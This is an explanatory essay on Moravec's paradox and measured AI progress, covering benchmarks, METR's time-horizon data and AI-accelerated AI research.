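The best-known prediction is Moravec's paradox, from Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. Moravec noticed that computers could play checkers as well as an adult but could not see or move as well as a one-year-old. He proposed that evolution explains the difference. Natural selection has refined perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people do both extremely well and find them easy. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because their brains are poorly adapted to it.

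Moravec's idea partly explained what roboticists already knew in 1988, but it also had implications for later decades. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024), then at Epoch AI, added that a skill's age is not enough to predict how hard it is to automate, because selection refines a skill only if being better at it leads to more offspring. Basic communication is old, for example, but computers exchange information far faster than people do. In December 2024, Erdil used the idea to forecast that AI would take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

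Mathematics has gone as Erdil expected. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes how OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them in October 2026. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 percent. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so most needed a general argument. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading AI systems as now superhuman at solving open mathematical problems.

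The evolutionary age of a skill can't be the only thing that determines how hard it is for AI, because a task that is trivial for one kind of program can be hard for another. Calculators have done arithmetic reliably for decades, but djbinder recalls that a few years ago people were mocking leading language models for failing to multiply numbers consistently.

Vision is still a weak point for AI models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers. People were least accurate on mathematical questions (76 percent) and most accurate on visual ones (84 percent). The models showed the opposite pattern, with 98 percent on mathematics and 83 percent on vision.

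Extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with mathematics. The strictest score required 16 correct answers per question, four for each of its four versions. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned less before answering, this score fell by 42 points in mathematics but only 3 in vision.

The 73 percent figure overstates the weakness. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, and 58 percent of the final questions included an image. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try, while individual people managed 91 percent on the original version of each question. *HumanSightBench* (2026) is a harder test, with 2,876 visual questions that people can solve. The best of eight models got 65.6 percent right, even with three attempts per question.

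Results with robots are mixed. *Skeptic* (2026) describes a model with 27 billion parameters that attempted seven robot tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing a plate to a stove. It never succeeded with routines it had developed itself, but it succeeded in 97.7 percent of trials with routines from a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5. On these simple tasks, the weaker model could carry out a good plan but could not come up with one, which is the opposite of what the paradox would suggest.

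Driving took much longer to automate than chess. Moravec's *Rise of the Robots* mentions an experimental vehicle that crossed the United States in 1995 and drove itself more than 95 percent of the time, but the remaining few percent took decades. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports on an analysis of more than 270 million driverless Waymo miles, which found that the company's robotaxis were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. In November 2026, however, California barred them from freeways after several entered a construction closure.

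Moravec's order has broadly held, but evolution may not be the reason. Plenty of text covers mathematics and programming in detail, but nobody has a comparable record of how hands move when they repair a sink. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) treats evolutionary refinement and data supply as separate explanations, and Erdil thinks both matter. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* suggests that quick, accurate feedback also matters, which a computer can get in chess but not in law.

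These explanations are hard to separate using mathematics and plumbing, because they make the same predictions about both. Driving and vision are more informative. Driving relies on evolutionarily old skills, and cars became good at it after companies had gathered an enormous amount of driving data, which favours the data explanation. Vision slightly favours the other explanation, since the internet is full of pictures and models still miscount the objects in them. However, captions rarely include the number of objects, so there may be less useful data than the number of pictures suggests.

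The choice of examples also makes the paradox look stronger. *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* points out that AI researchers seldom discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving those tasks out produces a negative correlation between how hard tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines. Kelly and colleagues found such a correlation, −0.64 across 19 categories of question, but they had chosen questions that looked easy for people and that models sometimes got wrong.

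### Steady trends and sudden scores

The dispute over pace also produced predictions. In 2018 Christiano argued that capabilities should rise smoothly because developers select for useful abilities from the start, whereas people who reason from the human leap expect many abilities to rise suddenly together. Moravec had already forecast steady progress in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), arguing that AI tends to improve as fast as researchers get better hardware.

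METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, has the best long series of data on AI progress. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates how long skilled people need for various software tasks, then calculates the task length at which an AI agent would succeed half the time. METR (2026) estimates that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. Growth therefore rose from roughly threefold to sevenfold a year. Up to March 2025, an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would approach infinity at a particular date.

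The series becomes unreliable where the two sides disagree most. METR does not trust its measurements above 16 hours, and it timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The newest models had no published figure as of October 2026.

Scores on a single test can rise much more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning by putting models in unfamiliar interactive environments. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the test launched in March, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1 percent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a version adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

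A model's score can jump even when its ability improves gradually. Suppose a game requires 30 correct moves in a row. A model that gets each move right 85 percent of the time finishes fewer than 1 percent of games, while one that gets each move right 99 percent of the time finishes 74 percent. If a model's error rate per move halved every two months, it would go from the first level to the second in about eight months of steady improvement.

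Kelly and colleagues' results show the same effect. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single answers, but 29.4 points behind when all 16 answers had to be right. The software around a model also affects its score, as the two ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-6.2 Astra show. Averages can also hide real jumps. METR's series combines more than a hundred tasks, so a breakthrough on a few of them would barely change it.

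People who expect gradual progress can therefore cite scaling laws and METR's series, and people who expect sudden jumps can cite ARC-AGI-3 and mathematics. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said he knew of no discovery by a language model, and 18 months later OpenAI published hundreds at once. The two sides can't settle the argument from this record until they agree on what to measure and how steep a rise counts as sudden.

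A better test of the evolutionary argument is whether many fields sped up together, because the human leap was in general ability. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes of pace in public records up to August 2026. These are some of its figures:

| Field | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Software security | Reported flaws in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 6 in all of 2025, 39 by early August 2026 |
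| Mathematics | New combinatorics papers on a preprint server | 377 in January 2026, 743 in July |
| Chess software | Strength of the Stockfish program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year, with no acceleration |
| Matrix multiplication | Best proved limit on the work needed for very large matrices | No acceleration |

METR concluded that discovery had accelerated sharply in software security and probably in mathematics, although more mathematics papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. It found no clear acceleration in algorithmic efficiency. This looks like uneven progress rather than a jump in every ability at once. But METR's survey came before the mathematical results of October and November and could not include discoveries that companies kept secret.

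### AI research done by AI

In 2013, Yudkowsky also predicted that an AI could use its abilities to improve its own design. AI systems have begun to do this, although people still direct much of the work.

The most detailed measurement is in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, summarises the work. A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on performance, computation and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computation did not explain the change, and METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the earlier period as March 2024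 to October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the result properly.

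METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small experiment in which participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and given eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment did not compare either model with working without AI, and it used a single task with an easily measured result. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that coding agents speed up its research but perform unevenly.

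AI that speeds up AI research could lead to better AI, which would speed up research further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds depends on how much each advance speeds up research compared with how much harder the next advance is. If the first advance takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of them will fit into two years. If each takes 10 percent longer than the last, progress slows despite the help from AI. A single measured doubling of pace isn't enough to determine which case is closer to the truth.

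METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but some bottlenecks may become noticeable only after everything else has sped up. If a fifth of a project's time goes on waiting for experiments to finish, the project would be only five times as fast even if AI did all the other work instantly. More chips would let researchers run more experiments at once, but some experiments can't start until others have produced results. Data could also be a limit. Erdil thought a shortage of high-quality data was the main obstacle to automating research, but that developers could probably get around it by paying people to produce data or generating it with models.

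The public record on algorithms is another reason for caution. In one long-running contest, entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. METR counted five contributions credited to AI by August 2026, which together made up a fairly small share of the improvement. AI companies may have made larger, undisclosed gains.

Evolutionary history has no close precedent for AI that improves AI. Human discoveries changed what people learned, and cooking and farming also changed how natural selection acted on some of their genes, but nobody could use a discovery to redesign a child's brain. Increases in evolvability did improve the search for better brains, but they took millions of years and involved no foresight. An AI model can help write the training code for its successor, which may be in use within months. We therefore cannot use fossils or the history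 of technology to estimate how fast this process will go.

### The order of abilities and the data they need

Moravec's most specific forecast was that AI would repeat the stages of animal evolution. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) describes robots with lizardlike minds that can do only what their programs cover, followed by mouselike robots that learn from rewards, monkeylike robots that rehearse actions in a simulated world, and finally humanlike robots that reason abstractly. In *Rise of the Robots*, he predicted the lizard stage by 2010 and the human stage by 2040.

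AI has not followed this order. Language models can prove theorems while miscounting the mugs in a photograph, and they never went through a stage when their abilities resembled those of a lizard or a mouse. Moravec put general abstract reasoning last because he thought a program's symbols have no meaning unless the program can connect them to the physical world. Text seems to have provided much of that connection, since the people who wrote it described what they saw and did. Animals therefore gained abilities in the order they did largely because every ancestor had to survive and reproduce, so no lineage could evolve mathematical ability before it could find food.

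Moravec also said it would count against the whole approach if robots had as much computing power as a brain but still lacked some animal skill, because brains might then have a basic ability that computers lack. He put the brain's power at 100 trillion instructions per second, and a single H100 chip now performs about ten times as many operations. But a robot that can't do something may only lack suitable training, so its failure would be weak evidence that brains have an ability computers lack.

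Language models need far more data than children do. If a child hears 20,000 words a day, that comes to about 73 million words in ten years. A training set of 10 trillion words is about 137,000 times as large. The comparison leaves out everything the child sees and touches, and a language model learns many more facts and languages than any child, but the gap is still very large.

Evolution may help explain this gap, although no one needed it to predict the gap. Erdil reasons that the brain must have better algorithms for at least some tasks, because leading AI systems already use more computation and much more data than a brain and would be superhuman if they also learned as efficiently. The brain's algorithms are not better for every task, however. Many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them fairly accurately.

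Because of the genomic bottleneck, a child can't inherit a large store of facts, but Erdil thinks the genome specifies how the brain learns, along with some basic instincts. Children also choose what to look at and try, which a network trained on a fixed set of text can't do.

Current models therefore use more data than learning requires. Children learn much more efficiently, though engineers may not find a way to match them soon. If they do, the largest gains may come in physical skills, where data is scarcest and progress has been slower than in mathematics.
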